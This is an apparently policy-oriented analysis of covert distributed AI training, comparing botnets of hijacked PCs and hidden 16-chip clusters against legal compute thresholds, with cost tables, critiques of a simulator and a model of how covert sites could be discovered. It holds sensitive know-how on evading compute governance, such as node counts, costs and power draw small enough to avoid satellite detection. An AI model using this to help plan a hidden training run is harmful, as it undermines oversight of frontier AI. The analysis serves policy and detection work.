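Compressing intermediate results is riskier than compressing the updates that replicas exchange, because an error in an intermediate result passes through every later layer and can grow. Pluralis, a startup that trains models on volunteers' hardware, has a method that avoids most of this error. The method, described in *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025; originally titled *Protocol Models*), restricts the output of nearly every layer to a small set of directions shared by all the devices. A device then needs to send only the position along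 those directions, which is about a hundredth of the data. *Subspace Networks* reports that models trained this way over 80 Mbps connections learn as well as models trained in a data centre.

In longer tests, compression raised the loss. In *ResBM*, Aboudib, Brady and colleagues (2026) compared Pluralis's method with their own, which leaves the layers unchanged and adds a small network on each side of a boundary between stages. One network compresses the 4,096 values per token into 40, and the other expands them again. In models of 2 and 3.5 billion parameters with eight or more stages, the loss was 0.24 to 0.30 higher with ResBM than without compression, and 0.40 to 0.45 higher with Pluralis's method. Aboudib and colleagues also rebuilt Pluralis's own 8-billion-parameter model, which has only seven stages. After 11 billion tokens, the gaps were 0.15 for ResBM and 0.19 for Pluralis's method.

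If the loss without compression was near 2.75, the level an earlier Pluralis run reached, closing gaps of 0.15 and 0.19 would take roughly 3 and 4.5 times as much computation, assuming that each doubling of computation lowers the loss by 3%. These estimates are probably too pessimistic, because each doubling lowers the loss by more than 3% early in training, and 11 billion tokens is early. But any penalty from compression is in addition to the penalty for training many replicas.

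Aboudib and colleagues work for Macrocosmos, a competitor of Pluralis, so they had an interest in the outcome of the comparison. But they reported a penalty for their own method and found that fewer boundaries reduce the penalty. Their largest test had 16 stages. Nobody has published a test with the 67 or more stages that a 100-billion-parameter model would need on gaming cards.

### Orion-100B

In 2026, Macrocosmos used ResBM to train a model of 100 billion parameters across separate sites, the largest so far with pipeline parallelism over the internet. *Orion-100B* (Cruz) reports that the run used 48 A100 chips in five US data centres. The A100 is the H100's predecessor and has a third of its speed and 80 GB of memory. The run had three replicas, each split into 16 stages with one chip per stage, so each chip held about 6.25 billion parameters. At 16 bytes each, these would take 100 GB,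 more than the chip's memory, so the engineers must have either moved data off the chip or stored it less precisely.

ResBM cut each transfer between stages from 140.6 MB to 2.2 MB. While training, the chips reached 30.8% utilisation, about 65% of the speed of chips in one building. They trained for 100 minutes at a time and then spent 22 minutes exchanging updates between replicas. Averaged over both periods, utilisation was about 25%.

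The run lasted two days and covered 1.1 billion tokens before Macrocosmos stopped it to save money. A model of this size should be trained on about 2 trillion. The run used 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP, and at the same pace the 48 chips would need more than eight years to reach 10^24. Orion-100B therefore gives evidence about training speed but hardly any about whether a model trained this way performs well. Cruz calls ResBM's compression lossless, but the ResBM paper, which he co-authored, reports a loss penalty in every test.

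Fast connections also helped. The median connection could send 856 Mbps and receive 1,322 Mbps, about ten times what Rahman assumes for a covert operator. At 100 Mbps, a 2.2 MB transfer would still take only 0.18 seconds, but the exchange between replicas would take over three hours for every 100 minutes of training if it slowed in proportion to the upload speed. Cruz suggests exchanging updates a tenth as often and compressing them, which would solve the problem if the model tolerated it. Macrocosmos left out that kind of compression because nobody had studied how it interacts with ResBM.

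Cruz leaves mixed hardware, machines that can drop out at short notice, untrusted participants and home computers to future work. A botnet operator would face all of these from the start. Macrocosmos had come closer to these conditions in June 2025, when it tried to train a model with 15 billion parameters on an open network, but the attempt collapsed almost immediately from overload and attacks.

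### What home computers have trained

Pluralis has gone furthest with consumer hardware. Its first public run, Node-0, trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on 36 billion tokens in just over three weeks. Snewin counts more than 1,700 consumer graphics processors over the whole run and 303 active participants, many with connections slower than 100 Mbps.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, Pluralis-8B, which has 8.6 billion parameters. It was trained on 500 billion tokens in 40 days by 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, and a few machines that Pluralis ran. Per unit of computing power, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s. The paper reports that the loss stayed close to that of a reference run in a data centre.

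CrowdGPT, which invites volunteers to train a model, is at a much earlier stage. The model card for its *Crowd-v1* lists about 658 million parameters, all still set to random values. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model needs 10.5 GB, so it fits on a single 12 GB GPU. The model card records 712 downloads in a month, but this doesn't show how many computers take part.

| Run | Parameters | Machines | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^24 |
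|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node-0 | 7.5 billion | over 1,700 consumer cards in total | 36 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 | 0.2% |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 330, mostly with consumer cards | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 2.6% |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 48 data-centre chips | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 0.07% |
| Crowd-v1 | 0.66 billion | not started at release | none | none | none |

Pluralis-8B is the best guide to what a botnet could do, and it was slow. It averaged 7.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s over the 40 days, equivalent to about 19 H100s at 40% utilisation. At that rate it would take a little over four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Still, the run used the volunteers' hardware reasonably well. Avraham and colleagues report 170,000 tokens per second and 4.2 tokens per 10^12 FLOP of available capacity, which implies a combined peak of about 40 H100-equivalents and a utilisation of 22%. The reference fleet's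 30% is somewhat optimistic for a split model, but not unreasonable.

Part of the difference comes from coping with unreliable machines. In Pluralis's system, a machine discards each piece of text as soon as it has passed on the result, so nothing is lost if the machine drops out. It therefore has to repeat its calculation when the gradient comes back, which adds a third to the total work.

### When machines vanish or lag

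Chips fail in data centres too. Over 54 days of training Llama 3.1-405B, a cluster of 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, or one per chip every six years. Home computers would drop out more often, because their owners turn them off.

A fixed chain of computers would be impractical here. If each computer stays on for seven hours at a time, a chain of 67 loses a member about every six minutes, and the rest have to wait for a replacement. Ryabinin and colleagues solved this by assigning a pool of machines to each stage. A coordinating program sends each piece of text to any free machine in the pool, favoring faster ones, and tries another if the first doesn't reply. They trained a model this way for about four weeks on 400 cheap cloud machines that the provider could take back at any time, and it learned about as well as a copy trained on 128 reliable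 A100s. The model had only 1 billion distinct parameters, which it reused to match the computation of a 13-billion-parameter model.

Each stage needs a fairly large pool of computers. Suppose each of 67 stages has 30 home computers, and each computer is online for 30% of the day, at random times. The chance that a given stage has no computer online is 0.7^30, or about 0.002%, and the chance that any of the 67 is empty is 0.15%. About 2,000 suitable computers could therefore keep a chain open nearly all the time. But real owners do not use their computers at random times, and a botnet concentrated in one region would lose most of its machines every night.

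Pools also drift out of balance as machines leave. Using dropout records from their own run, Ryabinin and colleagues simulated 32 hours of training and found that, without rebalancing, the network fell to 45% of its best possible speed by the last hour. Moving machines to understaffed stages every five minutes kept it at 89%. But a machine that moves has to download its new layers. For 1.5 billion parameters with AdamW's optimizer state, the download is 18 GB and takes 24 minutes at 100 Mbps.

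#### Catching up after an absence

The rest of the network continues to train while a machine is away or downloading, so the machine returns with outdated parameters. If it contributed immediately, it would set back the others' training. In Pluralis-8B, a machine more than three steps behind only received averaged parameters for the first 400 steps. For another 100 steps, it processed text to warm up its optimiser, but the network did not use its results.

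With 2,048 passages per step and about 4,000 tokens per passage, as in Snewin's example, a step took about 50 seconds and the whole catch-up procedure took almost seven hours. The reference fleet's computers are on for about seven hours a day, so under Pluralis's rules they would spend nearly all of that time catching up and contribute practically nothing. The delay matters little for volunteers who leave their machines on for days.

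A botnet operator could shorten the wait and accept some damage to the model, though how much is unclear. In smaller experiments with models of about 1 billion parameters, Avraham and colleagues found that training suffered when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging, and recovered once the failing machines were gone. Differences in speed mattered less, and training was unharmed when the fastest machines were ten times as fast as the slowest. In the live run, a machine that failed two of its last three averaging rounds shut itself down. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the network kept its speed.

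Node-0 had handled dropouts less well because ordinary participants did the averaging. When one of them dropped out halfway through, the others lost its portion, and some machines averaged with only a tenth of their peers. For Pluralis-8B, only Pluralis's own well-connected machines did the averaging.

#### Continuing without the missing replicas

Google has worked on the same problem at the level of whole replicas. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) uses a central program that combines updates as soon as a minimum number of replicas, the quorum, have sent theirs. The program leaves out the missing replicas and gives more weight to those that have processed more text.

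A quorum of one, where the program goes ahead after the first reply, keeps every chip busy but lowers the model's scores. In a test that trained a small model with eight replicas of unequal speed, waiting for all eight kept the chips busy 84% of the time, and the model averaged 54.4 on a set of text tests. With a quorum of one, the chips were always busy but the score fell to 51.4. Adding a short grace period for later replies, which fit into time the program had to spare, raised the score to 55.3 with no loss of speed.

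Decoupled DiLoCo also describes a simulated network of 1.2 million chips, each of which failed once a year on average. With eight replicas, the chips spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that also continued with fewer chips after a failure. The resulting models were equally good. In another experiment, the number of replicas rose from four to as many as 16 and fell again, to imitate a daily cycle. This shortened training by 38% without making the model worse, which suggests that computers available mostly in the evening could still speed up training.

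Those failures are still mild compared with a botnet's. In a network of 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, one fails every 26 seconds. If 100,000 home computers each go offline once a day, one drops out every 0.9 seconds. The simulated replicas were also large groups of data-centre chips, and the central program ran on stable machines.

### Wrong results

A machine can also stay online and return bad numbers, because of faulty hardware or because somebody wants to cheat. Projects that pay participants attract cheats. Snewin gives the example of a participant who sends random gradients, which take much less computation to produce than real ones. Node-0 defended against this only weakly, by checking that participants were running the right software.

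Covenant AI, whose 72-billion-parameter run was also open to anyone, scores the updates that participants submit. According to Sarfi and colleagues, rewards depend only on an analysis of these updates, so participants' software and hardware do not matter. Lidin and colleagues credit this system with allowing strangers to join and leave during the run. Scoring cannot have delayed the run much, since the nodes spent nearly all their time computing, but the organisers had at most 20 contributions to judge per round.

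Checking a machine's work is harder when the model is split across machines. An update to a complete replica can be tested by applying it and seeing whether the model's predictions improve, but a computer holding one layer out of ninety produces numbers that can't be judged on their own. The most direct check is to give the same work to a second machine and compare the answers. Doing this for everything would halve the network's useful speed. Checking one piece in twenty would reduce it by about 5% and would soon expose a machine that is always wrong, though one that is only occasionally wrong could go unnoticed for a long time.

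A botnet operator has less to fear from cheats, because the computers' owners don't know they are taking part and earn nothing. Bad results are more likely to come from overheated or faulty cards, or from security researchers or rival criminals who gain control of some of the machines.

### Machines that do not come back

Owners and antivirus software also remove machines from a botnet permanently. If this happens gradually, it is another kind of dropout, and the operator can replace the lost machines by infecting new computers at the same rate. Each new computer has to download its layers and catch up before it is useful.

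A seizure is different because it removes most of the machines at once, and pools and quorums work only if enough machines are left. In a split model, each infected computer holds only a small slice. If every machine in one stage disappears, those layers are lost and the rest of the model is useless without them. The operator therefore has to collect and store all the slices regularly. For a model of 100 billion parameters, each save takes 1.2 TB including AdamW's optimizer state, or 200 GB for the 16-bit parameters alone.

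That storage has to be on reliable machines that the operator controls, as do the programs that route the text and, if the operator copies Pluralis or Google, the programs that combine the updates. An operator who loses these servers can resume from a recent copy kept elsewhere, using whatever computers are left or newly infected, but has to start again if there is no copy.

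## Estimates with all the losses included

The reference fleet of 100,000 gaming computers could pass the European threshold in 129 days, but it would need much longer to match a model that a data centre trains with 10^25 FLOP. The extra time depends mainly on the number of replicas and, for home computers, on how many machines have to share each replica.

### The botnet

If each of the fleet's 100,000 computers held its own replica of the model, training would take 9.4 times as much computation as in one data centre, according to Epoch AI's formula. The 129 days would become 3.3 years. No botnet could work this way, because a home graphics card is too small to hold a large model.

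An operator who split each replica across 50 such computers could train a model of about 75 billion parameters. The fleet would then form 2,000 replicas, the penalty would fall to 4.4, and the run would take 1.5 years. But only 30% of the computers are on at any moment, enough for about 600 replicas. Having fewer replicas lowers the penalty further, and the 129 days already account for the hours when computers are off, so the run would take 1.2 years.

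Splitting a model has its own costs. At the 22% utilisation of Pluralis's network, instead of the assumed 30%, the 1.2 years become 1.7.

The reference fleet is also probably faster than a real botnet. If 6% of the two million Windows PCs assumed for 911 S5 have a useful graphics card, the operator gets 120,000 cards, mostly mid-range, with a peak speed of 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s and perhaps 12 GB of memory each. About 36,000 would be on at any moment. A 100-billion-parameter model needs 134 cards, so they could run about 270 replicas, with a penalty of 3.

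The table shows how long each network would need to match a model that a data centre trains with 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP.

| Network | To match 10^24 FLOP | To match 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Reference fleet, no losses | 13 days | 129 days |
| Reference fleet, 100,000 separate replicas (hypothetical) | 4 months | 3.3 years |
| Reference fleet, 2,000 replicas of 50 machines | 57 days | 1.5 years |
| Reference fleet, 600 replicas at a time, 22% utilisation | 61 days | 1.7 years |
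| Two million PCs, no losses | 36 days | just under a year |
| Two million PCs, 270 replicas at a time, 22% utilisation | 4.8 months | 4 years |
| The same, if compression triples the computation needed | 14 months | 12 years |

The last row allows for the damage from compressing the results that machines in a chain pass to each other. Macrocosmos's tests with seven stages implied a factor of roughly 3. The factor could be well above 3 with 134 machines in a chain, although Pluralis reported much less damage.

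At present, the longest training run worth doing for a botnet operator is about eleven months. The botnet of two million PCs could match a 10^24 FLOP model in that time if compression did little harm. If compression tripled the computation needed, the run would make sense only if strict regulation had slowed progress enough to make two-year runs worthwhile. Matching a 10^25 FLOP model would take too long even then.

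The same botnet would still perform 10^25 operations in about 16 months. A run of that length would cross the European threshold and produce a model equivalent to one trained in the ordinary way with 1.1 × 10^24 to 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

Even these times are somewhat optimistic. A run of 10^25 FLOP calls for a model of nearly 300 billion parameters, which would take almost 400 of these cards per replica. The times also leave out the time a computer spends catching up after its owner switches it back on. If a machine is on for seven hours a day and spends one of them catching up, the times in the last two rows grow by a sixth.

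### Rahman's model of hidden clusters

An operator with small clusters of data-centre chips avoids most of these problems, because a single node can hold a large model and stay on all day. Rahman built a simulator for this case. It searches for the cheapest hardware that can do a given amount of computation in 740 days, using nodes of at most 16 H100-equivalents connected at 100 Mbps. It assumes a latency of a tenth of a second, which hardly matters when an exchange lasts minutes. The simulator covers only pre-training, the hardest phase to distribute.

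It makes two deductions from the operations that the chips perform:

local-equivalent compute = operations performed × η

quality-adjusted compute = local-equivalent compute × χ

The first factor, η, is the distributed efficiency. Local-equivalent compute is therefore the amount of compute that would train a model of the same size equally well in one place. The second factor, χ, is a penalty for overtraining, which arises when the nodes have too little memory for a model of the right size.

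The efficiency η is itself a product of up to four factors:

| Factor | What causes the loss | Typical value |
|---|---|---|
| η_H | Replicas drift apart between exchanges | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| η_comp | Compression makes the updates less exact | 0.99 |
| η_rep | Averaging the updates of many replicas works less well | 0.15 to 0.90 |
| η_act | Nodes that share a replica compress the results they pass along | 1 if every node holds a whole replica |

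The first is η_H = 1 − α × log10(H), where H is the number of local steps between exchanges and α is about 0.05 for a model of 250 billion parameters. With 50 local steps, η_H is 1 − 0.05 × 1.7, or about 0.91. The value for compression comes from Covenant-72B.

The number of replicas causes the largest loss. The cheapest network for 10^25 FLOP has 34 nodes, each with its own replica, and an overall efficiency of 0.37. With 19 local steps, drift and compression together reduce efficiency to about 0.93, so η_rep must be about 0.40. Using 34 replicas therefore multiplies the computation needed by 2.5. Epoch AI's formula gives a multiplier of 2.0 for the same number of replicas.

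The fourth factor applies only when several nodes share a replica. Rahman puts it at 0.56 for eight stages with conservative settings, which means losing about 8% at each boundary between stages. At that rate, less than 2% of the training would remain useful in a botnet's chain of 50 home computers. Nobody knows whether the rate would hold, but the calculation shows that a small loss at each boundary can greatly change the estimate for a long chain.

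#### Why hidden clusters overtrain

Adding nodes increases the amount of training but not the size of the model that one node can hold. A node of 16 GH200s, an Nvidia chip about as fast as the H100 but with 144 GB of memory, can train a model with about 160 billion parameters. The 34 nodes would train this model on roughly 29 trillion tokens, or 180 per parameter. That is seven times the optimal ratio in Rahman's calculation, and χ is 0.63.

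The table shows the results for three thresholds and for the compute used to train GPT-4 and Llama 3.1-405B. The number of operations performed is the local-equivalent compute divided by η.

| Target (FLOP) | Nodes | Parameters | Operations performed | η | Local-equivalent compute | χ | Quality-adjusted compute | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 91 billion | 1.6 × 10^24 | 0.80 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 0.98 | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
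| 10^25 | 34 | 160 billion | 2.8 × 10^25 | 0.37 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 0.63 | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25) | 101 | 160 billion | 8.2 × 10^25 | 0.26 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 0.37 | 7.8 × 10^24 | $91 million |
| Llama 3.1-405B (3.8 × 10^25) | 625 | 250 billion | 2.5 × 10^26 | 0.15 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.32 | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 180 billion | 2.5 × 10^26 | 0.39 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 0.21 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

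The nodes in the first and last rows have 16 H100s each. Those in the Llama row have 50 A100s each, which have a lot of memory for their speed, and those in the other two rows have GH200s. The costs include servers and local networking, which bring the total to roughly twice the price of the chips alone, but leave out electricity, buildings and staff.

Exceeding the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty would take two sites and $1.6 million. Each of the 34 GH200 nodes would exceed the memory limit that MIRI has since added to the draft. Rahman estimates that obeying this limit would make the 10^25 FLOP run about 50% more expensive.

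Enough chips exist for any of these networks. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company that owns them. The 34-node network contains 544 chips and the 4,706-node network about 75,000, which is 1.7% of the 4.5 million untraced chips. Most of the untraced chips, however, are presumably in ordinary use by smaller companies.

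By the table's figures, two million hijacked PCs at 22% utilisation have the same useful speed, before distributed losses, as 19 of the GH200 nodes, which would cost about $17 million.

### Checking the estimates by hand

The row for 10^25 FLOP is easy to reproduce. A GH200 has an 8-bit peak speed of 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and 740 days are 6.39 × 10^7 seconds:

34 nodes × 16 chips × 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 6.39 × 10^7 seconds = 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP

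At 40% utilisation, the chips perform 2.8 × 10^25 operations. Multiplying by an efficiency of 0.37 gives 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP of local-equivalent compute, as in the table. The rows for 10^24 FLOP, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1-405B imply the same utilisation.

For 10^26 FLOP, the same calculation gives a utilisation of only 2.7%. In this network, unlike the others, two nodes share each replica, and the connection between them is so slow that the chips spend nearly all their time waiting. Each pair processes about 1,560 tokens per second, so a 100 Mbps connection can carry 64,000 bits per token. If the model's layers are as wide as GPT-3's, that is about five bits for each value.

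Stronger compression could cut the cost a lot. Macrocosmos shrank the same kind of data 64-fold in its Orion-100B run, to the equivalent of a quarter of a bit per value. If that brought utilisation back to 40%, about 310 nodes could do as many operations as the 4,706, for roughly $250 million. The model would be worse, but nobody has measured how much worse at this scale.

However, the efficiency of 0.39 in this row looks too high. The network has 2,353 replicas, yet it loses less than the 101-node network, whose efficiency is 0.26. This is probably because the pairs exchange updates every 3 steps instead of every 19, and the simulator models short rounds as strongly beneficial. Two of Rahman's runs support this explanation. They use the same 34 nodes and the same model, but the run with 20 local steps instead of 19 is 1.6% less efficient. The drift formula predicts a drop of only about 0.1%.

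Experiments suggest a smaller benefit from combining replicas more often. When Belilovsky and colleagues combined 64 replicas after every step instead of every 30, the loss was only 1.6% lower, which is equivalent to using about 1.4 times as much computation. The trend between those two simulated runs would predict almost three times as much. Charles and colleagues found that exchanging updates at every step gave the worst results.

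The $3.8 billion estimate could therefore be far too high or too low, because better compression would make the network cheaper and a realistic penalty for thousands of replicas would make it more expensive. Neither problem affects the estimate for 10^25 FLOP.

### Faster and slower connections

The next table shows the cheapest network for 10^25 FLOP of local-equivalent compute at different connection speeds, still with 740 days available.

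| Connection | Nodes | Local steps per round | η | Quality-adjusted compute | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbps | 3,082, in pairs | 4 | 0.42 | 9.5 × 10^24 | $2.79 billion |
| 30 Mbps | 168 | 61 | 0.15 | 6.2 × 10^24 | $119 million |
| Chinese average (47 Mbps upload) | 38 | 25 | 0.33 | 6.0 × 10^24 | $34 million |
| 100 Mbps | 34 | 19 | 0.37 | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| 300 Mbps | 23 | 7 | 0.54 | 4.5 × 10^24 | $19 million |
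| 1 Gbps | 16 | 2 | 0.82 | 5.7 × 10^24 | $12.9 million |

Raising the connection speed twentyfold, from 47 Mbps to 1 Gbps, cuts the cost by less than a factor of three. An operator who spends $900,000 on each node can easily afford a good connection, so speeds near 1 Gbps are realistic wherever fibre is available. The saving comes mainly from shorter rounds, so it is smaller than the table shows if the simulator exaggerates their benefit.

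Below 30 Mbps, the cost rises more than twentyfold because the cheapest solution changes from whole replicas to pairs of nodes. At 10 Mbps, those pairs would use less than half a percent of their chips' peak speed. Nobody would build such a network if there were an alternative, and there probably is one. Rahman argues elsewhere in the paper that the operator could cope with slow connections by compressing updates further and exchanging them less often. That argument is hard to reconcile with the $2.79 billion estimate, which should not be taken as the general cost of training at 10 Mbps.

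The expensive network produces the best model in the table. A pair of nodes can hold a model with 310 billion parameters, which is close to the ideal size for 10^25 FLOP, so overtraining wastes very little of the computation.

### Shorter runs

Rahman's claim that six months would be enough is wrong for most of these networks. In that time, the 34 nodes would reach only 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of local-equivalent compute, a quarter of their target. Even the operations performed, on which the European threshold is based, would total only 6.8 × 10^24.

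The claim holds for the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, which the 34 nodes would comfortably exceed. It does not hold for California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because even the largest network in the table would perform only about 6 × 10^25 operations in six months.

The next table shows how many GH200 nodes the operator would need to reach 10^25 FLOP in less time. In the last column, the figures for shorter runs are extrapolated from the trend in efficiency between 34 and 101 nodes.

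| Duration | To perform 10^25 operations | To reach 10^25 FLOP of local-equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|
| 740 days | 13 nodes, $12 million | 34 nodes, $31 million |
| Six months | 51 nodes, $46 million | about 270 nodes, $250 million |
| 4.5 months | 67 nodes, $61 million | about 420 nodes, $380 million |

Cutting the training time to a quarter takes about eight times as many nodes, not four, because efficiency falls as the network grows. At current rates of progress, runs longer than four and a half months aren't worth doing, so an operator today would face something like the last row. The $31 million estimate applies to a world where a treaty has slowed AI development enough for two-year runs to make sense.

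A short run with the original 34 nodes would miss the target, but it would waste less compute because the model would see far fewer tokens and be much less overtrained. Its quality-adjusted compute would be about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than a third of what the operator would get from the full 740 days.

### How reliable the estimates are

Rahman fitted the efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 replicas and 16 billion parameters. The simulated runs use models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many replicas, so the estimates become less reliable as the networks grow. The run with 34 replicas has only about twice as many as the largest of these experiments, while the run with 2,353 has almost 150 times as many.

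Newer experiments allow a rough check of the compute penalty of 2.5 estimated for the smaller network, which has 34 replicas. Horoi et al. and Belilovsky et al. tested 32 replicas of a 512-million-parameter model. The increases in loss they measured correspond to a penalty of 4.5 to 6.6 for the original DiLoCo method, and to penalties of 2.1 and 1.6 for the best newer methods. These conversions again assume that doubling the computation lowers the loss by 3%. The estimate of 2.5 lies between the penalties for the old and new methods.

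This estimate is probably somewhat pessimistic, because larger models tolerate many replicas better and the simulated model is over 300 times larger. For example, with the SPlus optimiser and 64 replicas, the increase in loss fell from 3.1% for a 178-million-parameter model to 1.4% for a 512-million-parameter one. The simulator is clearly pessimistic for very small networks. It deducts about 14% for using two replicas, while Charles and colleagues found that two replicas of a 10-billion-parameter model did slightly better than ordinary training.

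Better methods would make the run cheaper. If the lowest measured penalty, 1.6, also applied to the large model, 22 nodes would be enough for 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of $20 million. But no known method eliminates the penalty. *LACCO* tests four methods with 2 to 16 replicas, and all four performed worse each time the number of replicas doubled.

#### Speed in practice

The assumed speed of the nodes is a bigger concern than their efficiency. Each simulated node performs 1.27 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is 40% of its 8-bit peak. The nodes that trained Covenant-72B, the largest real run of this kind, had slightly more computing power but averaged 4.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, a third of the simulated speed. Rahman treats Covenant-72B as a successful test of the simulator because its nodes rarely waited for updates, although they ran far below their peak speed.

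At Covenant-72B's speed, the operator would need about 180 nodes to reach 10^25 FLOP of local-equivalent compute in 740 days, and the cost would rise from $31 million to about $160 million. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because Covenant AI had to use whatever machines its participants brought, whereas a single operator could use identical nodes and tune the software for them. But no published distributed run has reached the assumed speed over ordinary connections, and that speed is 40% of the 8-bit peak, or 80% of the 16-bit peak.

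#### Running out of text

The simulator also assumes that the operator never runs out of fresh training text. Rahman acknowledges that this is generous, since the largest runs would need tens of trillions of unique tokens. The 10^26 FLOP run would need even more, because performing 2.5 × 10^26 operations on a model with 180 billion parameters takes about 235 trillion tokens. That is 13 times as many as Marin 535B was trained on and 16 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 was.

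An operator with 20 trillion tokens would have to repeat them almost twelve times. The model learns less from each successive repetition, and the simulator does not account for this. The 34-node run needs 29 trillion tokens, so the same operator would go through the text about one and a half times, which should do little harm.

The penalty for overtraining is also uncertain. It depends on a formula that earlier researchers fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and the largest simulated run is about 400 times larger than that. Rahman points out that the formula could overstate or understate the penalty.

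#### Responses to the paper

Other researchers have so far built on these estimates more than they have tested them. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the costs as "unappealing, but not prohibitive" for anyone with a strong reason to develop frontier AI. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites the paper for the idea that a memory limit on unmonitored clusters might be a sufficient response, and suggests lowering the permitted cluster size if it is not. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) also cites the paper, but it is about finding hidden hardware. Barnett works at MIRI too, so an independent check of the simulator would be useful. The simulator's code is public, and users can enter their own assumptions.

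For now, the estimate for 10^24 FLOP is fairly solid, since the run would require only two nodes and Covenant AI has already done half as much computation with about twenty. The estimate for 10^25 FLOP is plausible, though the real cost could be several times higher. The estimate for 10^26 FLOP mainly shows that such a run would be very large and inefficient.

### Operations performed and quality obtained

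The largest simulated network performs 2.5 × 10^26 operations. Training in separate places reduces the effective total to 1.0 × 10^26, and overtraining reduces it further to 2.1 × 10^25. A data centre could therefore train an equally good model with about a twelfth of the operations.

Adding nodes of the same kind soon brings little improvement. Going from 34 nodes to 101 triples the cost and doubles the local-equivalent compute, but quality-adjusted compute rises by only about a fifth, from 6.4 to 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The model is still limited to 160 billion parameters, and training on more text can't make up for that indefinitely.

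Rahman considers the overtraining penalty too strict in moderate cases. Developers often overtrain on purpose because a smaller model takes less compute to run. This would matter to a covert operator, who has to run the model on hidden hardware too. The saving may justify training on several times the optimal number of tokens, as in the 34-node run. The 10^26 FLOP run uses 51 times the optimal number, far more than anyone would choose for this reason.

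The paper's figures do not support its conclusion that distributed training can produce models as capable as the current frontier. Even the $3.8 billion network achieves only 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of quality-adjusted compute, the same as Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 and less than a third of its estimate for GPT-5. An operator with better algorithms than OpenAI had when it trained those models would get a better model from the same compute, but a company with a data centre would also benefit from better algorithms.

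The paper's main cost estimates are for reaching 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP of local-equivalent compute. Legal thresholds are based on operations performed, so a covert run crosses them well before it reaches the same amount of local-equivalent compute. The 34 nodes would pass the European threshold about nine months into their two-year run.

The difference is greatest for California's threshold. At the simulated speed, 124 GH200 nodes would perform 10^26 operations in 740 days. They would cost about $112 million, compared with the paper's $3.8 billion. The resulting model would be about as good as one from a well-planned training run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP in one place. A company could train a better model in a data centre with 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold.

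## How a covert run could be discovered

An inspector, a neighbour or an unhappy employee could find any site of a covert run at any time while it lasts. If each site has the same chance p of discovery per year, the chance that somebody finds at least one of them is:

chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − p)^(sites × years)

The chance that one site goes unnoticed for one year is 1 − p. Raising it to the power of sites × years gives the chance that every site goes unnoticed for the whole run. The table applies the formula to two-year runs on Rahman's simulated networks.

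| Target (FLOP) | Sites | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 0.4% | 4% | 19% |
| 10^25 | 34 | 7% | 50% | 97% |
| GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25) | 101 | 18% | 87% | nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1-405B (3.8 × 10^25) | 625 | 71% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Nobody has measured p, so these percentages are only illustrations. By the same formula, the authorities would need a 3.3% yearly chance of finding each site to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 34 within two years. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, which needs only two sites, they would need a 44% yearly chance per site.

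Finishing sooner can increase the risk of discovery. Matching 10^25 FLOP takes 34 sites for 740 days or about 270 sites for six months. Because larger networks are less efficient, the shorter run uses 135 site-years instead of 69. At a 0.1% chance of discovery per site-year, this raises the overall chance from 7% to 13%. Rahman points out that a shorter run also costs more. However, the formula probably understates the risk of long runs, because it leaves out investigations that build on earlier clues.

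It also treats the sites as independent, which they would not be if they shared a supplier, a technician or a bank account. For a given p, shared risks make the authorities more likely to find nothing, but they also make one discovery more likely to expose several sites.

Finding one site might not reveal the others. If each site had a 0.1% chance of being discovered each year, the authorities would find about nine of the 4,706 sites in two years, and training could continue without them. If only one discovery in ten led investigators to the whole network, the chance of exposing it in that time would be 61% for the 4,706-site network and 0.7% for the 34-site network.

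### Buildings and electricity

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argued that even a divided run would need data centres too big to hide, and construction projects to connect them with fibre. This argument is no longer convincing for runs near 10^25 FLOP, since Rahman's nodes have 16 chips each and use ordinary internet connections.

Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, mostly by their cooling equipment. They may miss smaller ones, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. At the same power per chip, a 16-chip site draws about 16 kilowatts, about as much as a dozen households. All 34 sites together would draw around half a megawatt, and the 4,706 sites would draw 75 megawatts, which would be conspicuous in one place but not across thousands of buildings.

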